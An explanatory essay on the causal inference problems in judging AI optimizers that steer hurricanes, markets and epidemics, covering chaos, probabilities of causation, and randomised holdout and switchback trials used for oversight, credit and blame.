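# Holding AI systems accountable for interventions in weather, markets and epidemics

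## Why the outcome cannot show what the intervention did

An AI system that acts on the weather, a financial market or an epidemic changes something that happens only once. Holding the system accountable means working out what its action changed, deciding whether it may keep acting, and settling who deserves credit for a good result or must answer for a bad one. Each requires a comparison with what would have happened without the action, which nobody can observe. These systems are optimizers, meaning they choose actions to improve a measured result, such as storm damage, profit or hospital admissions.

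In a hypothetical case, forecasters expect a hurricane to reach a large city in a week. An optimizer has clouds seeded at a few points upstream as a nudge, a small deliberate disturbance that the atmosphere's own motion is supposed to amplify. Seven days later the storm comes ashore 300 kilometres up the coast, the city stays dry, and the operator reports a success. In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) used nudges of this sort to shift a simulated Hurricane Sandy by about 322 kilometres.

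Hurricanes end up 300 kilometres from where forecasters expected them without any intervention. In the 2025 season, the five-day forecasts of the best system, from Google DeepMind, were off by 165 nautical miles (306 kilometres), according to Heise's *AI beats meteorologists*, and those of the main US government model, the GFS, by about 360 (667 kilometres). Suppose that before the nudge, 40 out of 100 simulated futures had put the storm over the city. Even if the optimizer's nudges did nothing, about six in every ten such storms would miss the city, and each miss would count as a success.

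A bad forecast can also make a harmless intervention look harmful. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here's What That Means* reported that for Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, the GFS had an average five-day error of more than 500 miles and kept predicting a turn out to sea that never came. Suppose somebody had nudged Melissa, and an investigator used the GFS forecast to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The nudge would have appeared to drive a harmless storm into Jamaica.

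Nobody steers hurricanes today, but AI systems forecast the weather well. According to figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's forecasters in both the Atlantic and the Pacific up to early September 2026. The Center's science officer told the National Weather Service that the Center tested such models during 2025 and began to use them as guidance. In epidemics, too, officials mostly make the decisions and use models as guidance. Automation has gone further in markets, where trading programs have for years bought and sold without a person approving each order.

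### Two possible outcomes, one of them observed

Statisticians have a compact way of writing the problem down, which goes back to Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. In the version that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, made standard, there is a unit u (a patient, a plot of land, here a storm) and there are two things one might do to it, a treatment t and a control c. The unit has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u), the result if it gets the treatment, and Y_c(u), the result if it gets the control. The causal effect is the difference,

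Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Imbens and Rubin explain that the outcomes are called "potential" because only one of them will ever occur. The other is the counterfactual outcome. We can never observe both on the same unit, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Let Y be the distance in kilometres between the city and the point of landfall. Y_t, the distance after the nudge, is 300, and Y_c is what the distance would have been without it. If Y_c is 0, the nudge moved landfall 300 kilometres away from the city. If Y_c is 300, the nudge did not change the distance, and if Y_c is 500, it brought the hurricane 200 kilometres closer. The observed track is consistent with all three values of Y_c, and measuring it more precisely would not show which is correct.

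Holland also insists that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. For the hurricane, the natural alternative is leaving the storm alone, but it could equally be nudging the storm a day later or seeding it at a different site. An operator who picks the alternative after the intervention can make almost any action look good.

There are two general ways round the problem. One is to assume that a unit now behaves as it did before. In Holland's example, people believe that flicking a switch caused the light to come on because the room was dark a moment ago and they expect it would have stayed dark. The other is to estimate an average effect, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), by treating some units and leaving others alone. Both rest on assumptions that the data cannot fully test. The first assumption does not hold for a hurricane, which is never in the same state twice. Estimating an average requires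 many comparable storms and gives little information about any one of them.

### Why a simulation cannot fill the gap

The equations of the atmosphere are well known, so an investigator could run them again without the intervention to calculate where the storm would have gone. This works for only a few days, because small errors in the starting conditions grow until the result is unreliable, a problem the meteorologist Edward Lorenz set out in 1963.

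Lorenz, in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced a layer of fluid heated from below to three quantities: x, how fast the fluid turns over; y, the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid; and z, how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. They change according to

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(r − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − bz

with σ, r and b fixed numbers, usually 10, 28 and 8/3. There is no randomness in these equations: the same starting values always give the same future. Yet x, y and z never settle down and never repeat, and Lorenz proved that for systems of this kind such behaviour goes together with instability. Two states that differ imperceptibly may in time "evolve into two considerably different states". A system with this property is chaotic. Since every measurement of the real atmosphere contains some error, Lorenz concluded that an acceptable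 forecast of its exact state in the distant future may well be impossible.

How distant depends on how quickly errors grow. While an error is small it grows roughly exponentially, so that

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T),

where e₀ is the error at the start and T is the doubling time. Early computer models put T at five days, a figure that Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace to work by Jule Charney and colleagues in 1966. That was optimistic. Errors start in small eddies, where they grow fastest, and spread upward to larger ones, so the doubling time of the large-scale flow is only an upper limit, as *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) points out. For current AI weather models, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates 1.5 to 2.3 days.

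In an invented example, the wind measurements used for a forecast are wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the error doubles every T = 1.5 days, and the winds on two randomly chosen days of the same season differ by about 10 metres per second. The error grows to 0.4 metres per second after three days, 1.6 after six and 6.4 after nine. Around day ten it reaches 10 and stops growing, because the forecast is then as far from the truth as a day picked at random from the same season. Measurements ten times more accurate would delay this by T × log₂10, or about five days, whatever the starting error. If T were 2.3 days, the delay would be seven to eight days.

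If a nudge also changes the wind by 0.1 metres per second, the difference between the nudged and un-nudged storms grows at the same rate as the measurement error, reaching about 2.5 metres per second by day seven. This growth is how a small push could move a hurricane, but it also raises the uncertainty about the un-nudged wind to about 2.5 metres per second. The effect exceeds the uncertainty only if the nudge starts out larger than the measurement errors or is applied where disturbances grow faster.

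The predictability limit is the time after which a forecast is no better than long-run averages. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten days and found that cutting the starting error tenfold would add at most five more. They used ensembles, which are sets of simulations of the same situation that start from slightly different states. In one ensemble, the starting differences between the ten simulations were only a tenth as large as the real measurement uncertainty. After fifteen days, the forecasts looked like random draws from the climate of the season. One simulation put extreme cold over most of the United States and slightly mild weather over northern Europe, which actually had a severe cold spell.

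An ensemble gives an investigator a range of possible storms from which to estimate a probability, but it cannot recover the one storm that would have occurred without the intervention. The range also depends on the model. AI weather models need little enough computing power to run in very large ensembles, but Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that very small disturbances grow far more slowly in them than in physics-based models. They argue that this is because the training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. For larger starting errors, the two kinds of model behave alike. An AI ensemble may therefore represent ordinary forecast uncertainty fairly well but still give the wrong effect for a very small intervention.

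Some researchers question the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim took 732 forecasts from 2020 and used the known later weather to search for the starting states that would have made the AI model GraphCast most accurate. Errors at ten days fell by 86 percent, and in a smaller set forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. When the same starting states went into another AI model, the improvement peaked at 21 percent, which suggests that much of the correction compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The result is still relevant because an investigator looking back at a storm also knows the later weather, but only for the storm that was nudged, not for the one that would have occurred without the intervention.

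One might use the record of the nudged storm to infer its starting state, then run the model from there without the nudge. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar procedure on Lorenz's three equations. The study simulated a noisy system, inferred its hidden states and parameters from imperfect observations, and estimated what would have happened had x started 0.0001 higher. The reconstruction of actual events was accurate, but the counterfactual went wrong after about 500 time steps even with the true parameters, about 300 with estimated ones, and about 10 with parameters drawn from the range the data allowed. Part of this error comes from the test itself, since the reference path left out the random noise that the estimates included. Still, a model's close match to what happened is not enough reason to trust its account of what would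 have happened.

### Feedback and the lack of a second run

The main obstacle in weather is chaos, but in epidemics and markets it is usually feedback, because people react to the intervention or to the forecast that prompted it. Suppose an optimizer predicts that hospitals will overflow in three weeks and recommends closing schools. Many people read the prediction and stay at home before any school closes, and the hospitals cope. To find the effect of the closures, investigators must remove them from the simulation and also decide whether the prediction would still have been published and how frightened people would have been. In a market, a large purchase raises the price directly, and other traders who see that somebody wants to buy then buy or sell in response. A simulation without the purchase must therefore also change what those traders did.

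A storm forecast can change how many people die by changing what they do, though it does not affect the storm itself. An optimizer judged on deaths rather than on the storm's track therefore faces feedback in weather as well.

Epidemics and markets are not always chaotic in the strict sense, so the argument about weather does not fully apply to them. Errors in a chaotic system grow until they are as large as the whole range of outcomes. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially, but an error in the count grows at the same rate. If one estimate starts at 100 cases and another at 110, after five doublings they stand at 3,200 and 3,520, still 10 percent apart. When Aalaila and colleagues repeated their test on logistic growth, in which a quantity rises quickly and then levels off, the counterfactual estimates stayed close to the reference. Some epidemic models do become chaotic for some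 parameter values, and with noisy and partial data it is very hard to tell a chaotic system from one that is merely complicated. Still, a simulated baseline for an epidemic may hold up for longer than one for a storm, provided that the assumptions about behaviour are right, and those are often the weakest part of the model. Market prices can be unpredictable without being chaotic, simply because they respond to unpredictable news.

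Even if a system were calm and well understood, and nobody reacted, we still couldn't rerun an event without the intervention. A laboratory can reset its equipment and repeat an experiment without the treatment, but Hurricane Melissa happened only once. Each market crash or epidemic wave also happens once, in a population that the previous one has changed. Collecting many cases helps with estimating average effects, but few storms, crashes or outbreaks are similar enough to compare, and there are fewest cases of the rare disasters that matter most.

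### Oversight, credit and blame

The purpose of the judgement determines how much the missing comparison matters. Suppose the nudged hurricane misses the city and floods a small town 300 kilometres away.

Oversight means deciding beforehand whether the optimizer may act, and revising that decision while it runs. The outcome cannot inform the decision because it has not happened yet. Oversight requires honest estimates of the probabilities for both the town and the city, with and without the nudge, and some assurance that operators can stop the system. If the ensemble forecast showed a one-in-three chance that the town would flood and the approving official never asked about it, the approval would have been bad even if the storm had gone harmlessly out to sea.

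Credit is a judgement about whether the optimizer makes things better, and so whether it deserves more money, trust or freedom. That judgement depends on the average effect over many occasions, and one spared city is almost no evidence of it. Holland's statistical solution can estimate the average effect, and the operator does not have to prove that any particular storm would have struck.

Assigning blame is harder than estimating an average effect, because the town's residents want to know whether this particular flood would have happened anyway. Holland distinguishes measuring the effects of causes from finding the causes of a given effect, and blame requires the second. It calls for evidence about one storm, usually the probability that the flood would not have happened without the intervention, given that both occurred (the probability of necessity). It also calls for a judgement about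 conduct, since an operator may have caused the flood despite taking every reasonable precaution.

The same counterfactual question is much easier to answer inside a computer. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates how an AI model's behaviour would have differed without one stage of its training, and uses that single estimated effect to assign credit or blame to the stage. A developer who doubts the estimate can, at some expense, retrain the model without the stage. The people of the flooded town cannot rerun the weather without the intervention. They may still have a good claim against the optimizer, even if it has on average saved many more homes than it has flooded.

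## Choosing between a claim about the outcome and a claim about its probability

The residents of the flooded town want to know whether the nudge caused their flood. The usual test is the but-for test, under which an act caused an event if the event would not have happened without it. This works well enough for burglaries and car crashes, but in a chaotic system far too many acts pass the test, and an operator who lowered a risk can look responsible for every disaster that happens anyway. It is often better to make the weaker claim that the act raised or lowered the event's probability by a certain amount.

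### Why almost any earlier act passes the but-for test

The best-known illustration of chaos is a butterfly that flaps its wings in Brazil and sets off a tornado in Texas a month later. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park assumes that the atmosphere follows deterministic laws and compares the real atmosphere with a copy that is identical except that the butterfly keeps still. A month later, the two have quite different weather. A tornado at one particular place and hour is very rare, so the copy almost certainly lacks it, and the flap passes the but-for test.

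Yet the flap does not change the tornado's probability. The butterfly could flap or keep still in a great many slightly different ways. In both groups, the ways that lead to a tornado are finely mixed with those that don't, without any pattern, and they make up the same proportion. Removing the flap is therefore like rolling the dice again. Lorenz remarked that if a flap can help produce a tornado, it can just as well help prevent one.

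Over long enough periods, nearly every large event depends in this way on nearly every earlier one, which Park calls "counterfactual rampancy". Suppose an event has probability p whether or not some earlier act took place. Without the act, chance would decide the outcome afresh, and the event would fail to happen with probability 1 − p. If a tornado had a one-in-100,000 chance, every airliner, ship and lawnmower of the previous month was a but-for cause of it with probability 99.999 percent. For sunshine in the Mojave desert, Park's example of a very likely event, the figure might be 5 percent. The probability that an act was a but-for cause therefore depends largely on the event definition, meaning the variable, threshold, area and period that decide whether an event counts as having happened. A more exact definition makes the event less likely, which makes it more likely that any given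 earlier act was a but-for cause.

An act can also leave a probability unchanged because it could not have affected the outcome. In Park's contrasting case, a man sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas, and no change to the sneeze would have prevented the tornado. Statistics on how often tornadoes follow sneezes and wing flaps cannot distinguish the two cases, because they show no effect in either.

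Philosophers disagree about whether the butterfly's flap is a cause at all. Theories that require a cause to raise the probability of its effect exclude it, while theories built on the but-for test tend to include it. Park concludes that the ordinary concept of causation gives no definite answer. The difficulty for accountability is more practical, because a test that counts every airliner over the Atlantic as a cause does not help anyone judge an optimizer.

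### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, replace the yes-or-no question of whether an act caused an event with probabilities. The probability of necessity is the probability that the event would not have happened without the act, given that both happened. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the event would have happened with the act, given that neither did.

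The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency can differ widely. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of somebody who fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away. The victim would not have been hurt without the shot, so the probability of necessity is close to 1. Such a shot would hardly ever hit anyone, so the probability of sufficiency is close to 0. A court looking back at the injury cares about necessity, while a planner who wants a policy to achieve its aim cares more about sufficiency.

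To calculate necessity for a flood, suppose an investigator knows p1, the probability of the flood with the nudge, and p0, the probability without it. Every storm belongs to one of four kinds. Let a be the share of storms that flood the town either way, b the share that flood it only with the nudge, c the share that flood it only without the nudge, and d the share that never flood it. Then

a + b = p1
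a + c = p0
a + b + c + d = 1.

If the nudge and the flood both happened, the storm was of the first or the second kind, and the nudge was a but-for cause only if it was of the second. The probability of necessity, PN, is therefore

PN = b/(a + b) = 1 − a/p1.

The two probabilities do not fix a, but they limit it. It cannot be larger than p0 or p1. It also cannot be smaller than 0 or than p0 + p1 − 1, because the four shares would then add up to more than 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of a into the formula gives Tian and Pearl's bounds:

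max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1).

These bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is compatible with the same p0 and p1. Counting more floods would let us estimate the two probabilities more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the range between the bounds, because nobody ever observes the same storm both with and without the nudge.

The derivation assumes that the nudged storms were no different, on average, from the others. An optimizer that chooses when to intervene breaks this assumption, but its choices can also be evidence. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the drug seems responsible for only one in eight deaths among its users. When patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 per 1,000 of them die, against 28 per 1,000 of those who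 refuse it. Because refusers are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall. The trial found the same death rate without the drug, so the refusers account for all the deaths that would occur if nobody took it. This means that nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug killed every one of them who died.

Tian and Pearl invented the numbers to make the point. Investigators could in principle do something similar for storms by combining a record of the optimizer's own choices with holdouts, randomly chosen occasions when it is not allowed to act, though they would need a great many comparable storms.

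### Why greenhouse gases are an easier case than a nudge

The bounds narrow to a single value if the act never prevents the kind of event it can cause. This assumption is called monotonicity. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. Under this assumption, no storm is of the third kind, so c = 0 and a = p0, and the probability of necessity is 1 − p0/p1. Climate scientists call this quantity the fraction of attributable risk, the share of an event's probability that is due to the act.

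Hannart and colleagues defend monotonicity for greenhouse gases. It would fail only if, under some conditions, a heatwave occurred without the added gases but not with them, with everything else unchanged. They consider this physically unrealistic for a broad class of events. They also think climate scientists are often too cautious in saying only that emissions made a type of event more likely. They argue that if the probability of necessity is high, scientists may say that emissions probably caused the particular event, in the sense that it would not have happened without them.

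The defence is weaker than it looks, because "everything else" does not stay unchanged in a chaotic atmosphere. A different amount of carbon dioxide soon changes the day-to-day weather, so some summers that would have had a heatwave will not have one. This matters little for greenhouse gases, because 1 − p0/p1 is still a lower bound without monotonicity, and for the European heatwave of 2003 that bound is about 0.9.

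A nudge has no such margin. It is meant to work by letting small differences grow, which can bring a storm to a city as well as take one away. The same problem arises when storms are steered without relying on chaos. A push that moves storms 300 kilometres up the coast spares some places and floods others, and a city in the middle escapes some storms and receives new ones. If the nudge lowers the overall risk, p0 is larger than p1 and the lower bound drops to zero. The fraction of attributable risk becomes negative, so it can no longer be read as a share of the risk.

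### A nudge that cuts the flood risk from 30 to 20 percent

Suppose a nudge to a storm cuts a city's risk of flooding from 30 to 20 percent (p0 = 0.3, p1 = 0.2). Nudging 100 such storms would reduce the expected number of floods by ten. The number of floods the nudges cause and the number they prevent depend on how many of the storms would flood the city with or without a nudge.

| Assumption | Floods either way | Only with the nudge | Only without the nudge | Never | If a flood came, chance the nudge caused it | If none came, chance the nudge prevented one |
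|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge never causes a flood | 20 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Outcomes independent | 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 | 70% | 30% |
| No overlap | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100% | 37.5% |

The first row assumes monotonicity in the direction that favours the operator. The second row assumes that the two outcomes are independent given the forecast, so knowing what the storm would have done without the nudge would not help anyone predict what it did with the nudge. The share of storms that flood the city with or without the nudge is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. If the city floods after the nudge, the probability that the nudge was a but-for cause is 14/20, or 70 percent. If the city does not flood, the probability that the nudge prevented a flood is 24/80, or 30 percent. The first and last rows give the bounds on these probabilities, which are 12.5 to 37.5 percent for a prevented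 flood and 0 to 100 percent for a caused one.

Under independence, then, a nudge that helped the city on average was probably a but-for cause of each flood that followed it. An airliner that crossed the region at the same time and changed no probabilities is even more likely to have been one, if independence holds for it too. With the nudge but without the airliner, the flood risk is still 20 percent, so the probability that the airliner was a but-for cause of the flood is 80 percent.

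The same argument can be made against an operator who does nothing. Suppose the optimizer does not intervene and the city floods. The nudge would have lowered the risk by only ten percentage points, but under independence the probability that it would have prevented this flood is 24/30, or 80 percent. Under monotonicity the probability is 10/30, or about 33 percent.

*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) explains when it is reasonable to assume independence. It uses diagrams that link each variable to its direct causes and give the variable's probability for every combination of those causes. If the results under different combinations are independent, the probability of necessity has a single value that investigators can calculate from ordinary observations. When the act is the only direct cause in the diagram, that value is 1 − p0, which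 gives the 70 percent. The assumption suits cases where investigators can observe all the direct causes. It fails when a hidden factor influences the outcome both with and without the act.

Moisture could be such a factor for a storm. Suppose half of these storms are unusually wet and the forecast missed this. The nudge cuts the risk of a flood from 50 to 35 percent for wet storms and from 10 to 5 percent for the rest, so the averages are still 30 and 20 percent. If the outcomes with and without the nudge are independent within each group, 9 storms in 100 would flood the city either way, and the chance that the nudge caused a given flood falls from 70 to 55 percent.

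For an act that weakens a storm, the truth should lie between monotonicity and independence, and where it lies depends largely on the lead time. Removing a little rain from a storm six hours before landfall removes it from nearly every possible version of that storm, so a few floods become near misses and hardly any new ones appear, as in the first row. If the nudge comes a week ahead, the nudged and un-nudged storms have time to diverge until they share little beyond what the forecast already contained, which is close to the second row. Halfway between the two rows, 13 storms in 100 flood the city both with and without the nudge, and the probability that the nudge caused a given flood is 35 percent. Well past the predictability limit, the outcomes are independent, but the nudge no longer lowers the risk of a flood, because the risks with and without it have both returned to the long-run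 average.

Steering can fall outside this range. If a nudge moves every storm by more than the width of the city, every storm that floods the city would otherwise have missed it, so the third row applies even at short lead times.

An investigator can estimate the overlap by running each simulation in an ensemble twice, with and without the nudge, and counting the pairs in which the city floods both times. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the model simulates the growth of small differences. Very small disturbances grow too slowly in AI weather models, so the paired storms would stay alike for too long, and the investigator would underestimate both the floods that the nudge caused and the floods that it prevented.

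### Reconstructing one particular event

So far the calculation has treated the storm as a typical member of its ensemble. After the storm, investigators know much more about it. They can infer the conditions from what happened, then rerun a model under those conditions without the intervention.

This procedure failed on Lorenz's equations in the study by Aalaila and colleagues, even though they gave it the exact form of the equations. They tried 200 sets of parameters, each with 200 guesses at the hidden state, and gave more weight to those that matched the observations. A second pass, backwards in time, accounted for later observations. They used whatever the fitted model left unexplained at each step as their estimate of the random noise in the system, and fed these estimates into the rerun from the altered start.

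Repeating the test on the Rössler system, a simpler set of three chaotic equations, gave the same result. With more noise, the errors in both systems were high throughout.

The estimates held up for logistic growth, but this is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers doubled the starting value from 10 to 20, a far larger change than the shift of 0.0001 in the chaotic systems. The counterfactual was still easy to get right, partly because the change made no lasting difference. Logistic growth approaches the same ceiling from either start, and it had settled by about step 1,000.

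The study scored each rerun by its distance from a reference path, so it tested claims about outcomes. It did not test whether the reruns together gave the right probability for a broad event, such as one variable being above a threshold at a given time. They might do so long after each rerun had diverged from the reference path, just as an ensemble of weather forecasts can still give an accurate probability of a wet week when it can no longer predict where a storm will go.

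### Whether there is a fact to find

Some philosophers think that even with complete information, we often couldn't say what would have happened. On David Lewis's account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when, among the possible worlds where A happens, B happens in all those most like ours. Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that hardly any such statement is true in a world with chance. If a coin is never tossed, it is false that it would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails, because the circumstances determine the chance of heads but not the result.

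Even a very high probability of an outcome does not make it true that the outcome would have happened. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of winning made it true that ticket 1 would lose a lottery. The same would then be true of every other ticket, so no ticket would win, but one must. Hájek also draws on Lewis's principle that "would" and "might not" contradict each other. If the town might have flooded without the nudge, it is false that it would have stayed dry. On this principle, the residents' claim and the operator's denial are both false for any p0 strictly between 0 and 1.

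A second argument starts from the vagueness of the "if". *Unspecific antecedents*, an essay on this argument, gives the example of a man whose medication reacts badly with wine. If drinking wine would make him sick, it seems that drinking red wine must too. By the same reasoning, "without the nudge the town would have stayed dry" has to hold for every way of leaving out the nudge. The aircraft might have stayed in its hangar, or flown the same route without releasing anything, and in a chaotic atmosphere each leads to a different storm. An investigator can reduce the problem by specifying the alternative in advance, but can never specify every detail.

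Mellor (2018), in *Chances and Conditionals*, replies that chances do not make these statements false. He holds that chances are compatible with determinism, so hidden conditions may settle what would have happened, and that even real indeterminism does not rule this out. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that there are unobservable facts about what would have happened that nothing else explains. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra Counterfactism*. Park describes Dorothy Edgington's view that a conditional whose "if" part is false is neither true nor false, and that how acceptable it is depends on the probability of its second part given its first.

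Mellor's reply fits the weather fairly well, because chaos does not require chance. Lorenz's equations, for example, are chaotic but deterministic. If the atmosphere is also deterministic, and somebody specifies the alternative completely, there is a fact about what the storm would have done, though nobody could discover it. If there is real chance at the smallest scales, chaos may amplify it enough to affect the storm, in which case Hájek's argument applies.

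The dispute changes the numbers very little. Under independence, the 70 percent in the flood example is 1 − p0. Stefánsson could read it as our confidence in a hidden fact, and Hájek as the chance the city would have had of staying dry. Both readings make sense of p0 and p1, so we can make claims about them without settling the dispute.

### Which claim suits which purpose

Whatever the purpose, somebody has to define the event first, because the definition can change the answer. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, show that an extreme threshold tends to make a cause look necessary and a mild one tends to make it look sufficient. They propose using the threshold at which the cause is most likely to be both. That probability is 0.95 for the warming trend of the past century, but only 0.35 for an Argentinian heatwave in December 2013, at a threshold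 too low to describe a heatwave. Researchers looking for the clearest evidence may reasonably search for a threshold this way, but an operator or claimant with money at stake should not be free to do so after the event.

Claims about probability are enough for both oversight and credit. Oversight needs p0 and p1 for every place the nudge could affect. Credit needs the average change over many occasions, which in the flood example is ten fewer floods per 100 storms. If the outcomes with and without the nudge are independent, an operator could truthfully claim to have prevented 24 floods per 100 storms, but that claim would leave out the 14 that the nudge caused.

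Blame is the one purpose that calls for a claim about the outcome, and the claim is safe only if the act raised the event's probability enough to make 1 − p0/p1, the lower bound on the probability that the act caused the event, high. Suppose the nudge raised the small town's flood risk from 5 percent to one in three. The lower bound is 85 percent, and the probability would be 95 percent if the outcomes with and without the nudge were independent, so the residents can say that the nudge very probably caused their flood without settling how chaotic the storm was. How high the bound must be is a legal question. For the city whose risk fell from 30 to 20 percent, the bound is zero, and the most anyone can responsibly say is that the flood happened even though the nudge had made it less likely.

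## Testing actions by randomised trials and physical traces

To measure how much an optimizer changes a probability, investigators need occasions on which it did not act. Occasions when it chose not to act are not a fair comparison, because its reasons for holding back may be related to the outcome. A better method is to decide at random, each time the optimizer proposes an action, whether it may proceed. Meteorologists have tested cloud seeding this way since the 1960s. More recently, they have learned to track the effect of seeding on radar for the first hour or two, which can show whether it changed a single cloud.

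### Drawing lots for when the system acts

Investigators first define the trial's unit, which might be a storm, a day or an hour of trading, and the result they will measure for it. Someone then decides whether each unit qualifies before anyone learns whether it is a holdout. Staff who knew in advance that the next unit was a holdout could save a promising cloud for later.

The Israel 4 experiment, a trial of cloud seeding in northern Israel from 2013 to 2020, enforced this order with sealed envelopes. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment*, by Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, reports that the staff checked nine conditions, including wind direction, cloud temperature and whether a plane was available. If the day met them all, the staff opened the next envelope to see whether to seed. Seven of every 14 envelopes for one-day units called for seeding, but the staff did not know this, so they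 could not deduce the contents of the last envelopes in each batch.

The operator also has to record each unit's probability of becoming a holdout before the draw. The analysis needs these probabilities, and an operator who reconstructs them afterwards can adjust them until the result looks good.

Units need gaps between them if the effect of an action in one can last into the next. Statisticians call this carryover, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of it to Cochran in 1939. A gap of hours may be enough for the direct effect of seeding a cloud. A nudge meant to work over a week needs a gap about as long as the predictability limit. After that, any remaining effect only adds noise to the later units, without favouring either group.

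Analysts count each unit in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if it didn't receive the assigned treatment. On one day assigned to seeding in Israel 4, the plane never took off because there was hardly any rain. Benjamini and colleagues still counted the day as seeded. Dropping it would have removed a dry day from the seeded group while leaving similar days among the holdouts.

The last step is to compare the real result with the results that other draws would have given. Suppose eight storms qualify, the draw picks four for nudging, and those four turn out to be the least damaging of the eight. If the nudge did nothing, each storm would have done the same damage under any other draw. There are 70 ways to choose four storms out of eight, and only one gives a result this good, so the probability of getting it by luck alone is 1/70, or 1.4 percent. This probability is the p-value,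 and calculating it requires no model of the atmosphere. For Israel 4, the researchers had a computer make 10,000 new draws and counted how many gave a better result than the real one. The new draws had to follow the same procedure as the real one, including its mistakes. The staff had used four of the assignments twice because of duplicate envelopes, so every new draw did the same.

Every nudge has some effect in a chaotic atmosphere. The test is still useful, because a nudge that changes every storm without making storms better or worse overall would pass it about as rarely as one that had no effect.

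### Correcting for unequal odds

Few operators would decide by coin toss whether to act against a dangerous storm. They can still run a trial in which the optimizer acts more often when the danger is greater, as long as every decision is partly random. In a hypothetical example with 100 severe-forecast storms and 100 mild-forecast storms, the optimizer nudges 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, and the nudge reduces damage by a tenth.

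| Forecast | Nudged storms | Average damage (millions) | Holdouts | Average damage (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Mild | 10 | 18 | 90 | 20 |

The nudged storms do 82.8 million in damage on average and the holdouts 28 million, so the nudge appears to triple the damage. Inverse-probability weighting removes the distortion by dividing each result by the probability of the draw that produced it. A severe storm had only a 10 percent chance of being a holdout, so each of the ten severe holdouts counts as ten storms. Each of the 90 severe storms that were nudged counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The weighted average damage is 54 million if the optimizer had nudged all 200 storms and 60 million if it had nudged none, so the true average effect of the nudge is to reduce damage by 6 million.

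The estimate, however, depends heavily on a few storms. If one of the ten severe holdouts had done 300 million in damage instead of 100 million, the estimated benefit would have risen from 6 million to 16 million. If the optimizer always nudged severe storms, the method could not estimate the effect of nudging them, because there would be no severe holdouts to weight. An overseer who wants to know whether the system works in dangerous conditions therefore has to insist on a minimum share of holdouts among severe storms, even though those holdouts cost the most.

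### Switching a single system on and off

In markets and cities, it is often impossible to treat some people and leave the rest as a comparison. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tries a new pricing algorithm on some of its drivers. Those drivers change their behaviour, which changes how many passengers are left for the others, so the comparison is biased. Companies instead run a switchback experiment, in which they treat the whole city as one unit and switch the algorithm on and off at random times. Earlier work by Bojinov and Shephard used the same design to compare how well algorithms and human traders carry out large financial orders.

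Suppose the effect of a trading optimizer lasts for m further hours after it is switched off. An hour then shows what permanent use of the system would do only if the system was on during that hour and the m hours before it. For the comparison, it has to have been off for just as long. Over T hours, the estimated effect is

(1/(T − m)) × Σ [Y_t × on_t / P(on_t) − Y_t × off_t / P(off_t)],

where Y_t is the result in hour t, on_t is 1 if the system was on for that hour and the previous m (and otherwise 0), off_t is the same for the system being off, and P is the probability of each under the random schedule. The sum runs over the hours after the first m. This is inverse-probability weighting again, applied to stretches of time.

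Switching too often leaves few unbroken stretches, while switching too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues found that the worst-case error is smallest when the operator tosses a fair coin about once per carryover period, with a block of double length at each end. In a 12-hour trial of an effect that lasts two hours, the operator tosses the coin at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9. One toss determines whether the system is on throughout hours 2 to 4, so if it is, hour 4 counts double. Two tosses determine whether it is on throughout hours 5 to 7, so if it is, hour 7 counts four times.

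A day like this might produce millions of price records, but it contains only four coin tosses and so only 16 possible schedules. Re-drawing the schedule could never give a p-value below 1/16, or about 6 percent, however large the effect. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that such experiments produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. Re-drawing is also difficult because the hypothesis that leaving the system on gives the same result as leaving it off does not determine what would have happened after a mixture of the two. The paper's proposed test therefore swaps only whole stretches during which the system stayed on or stayed off, and keeps the rest of the schedule fixed.

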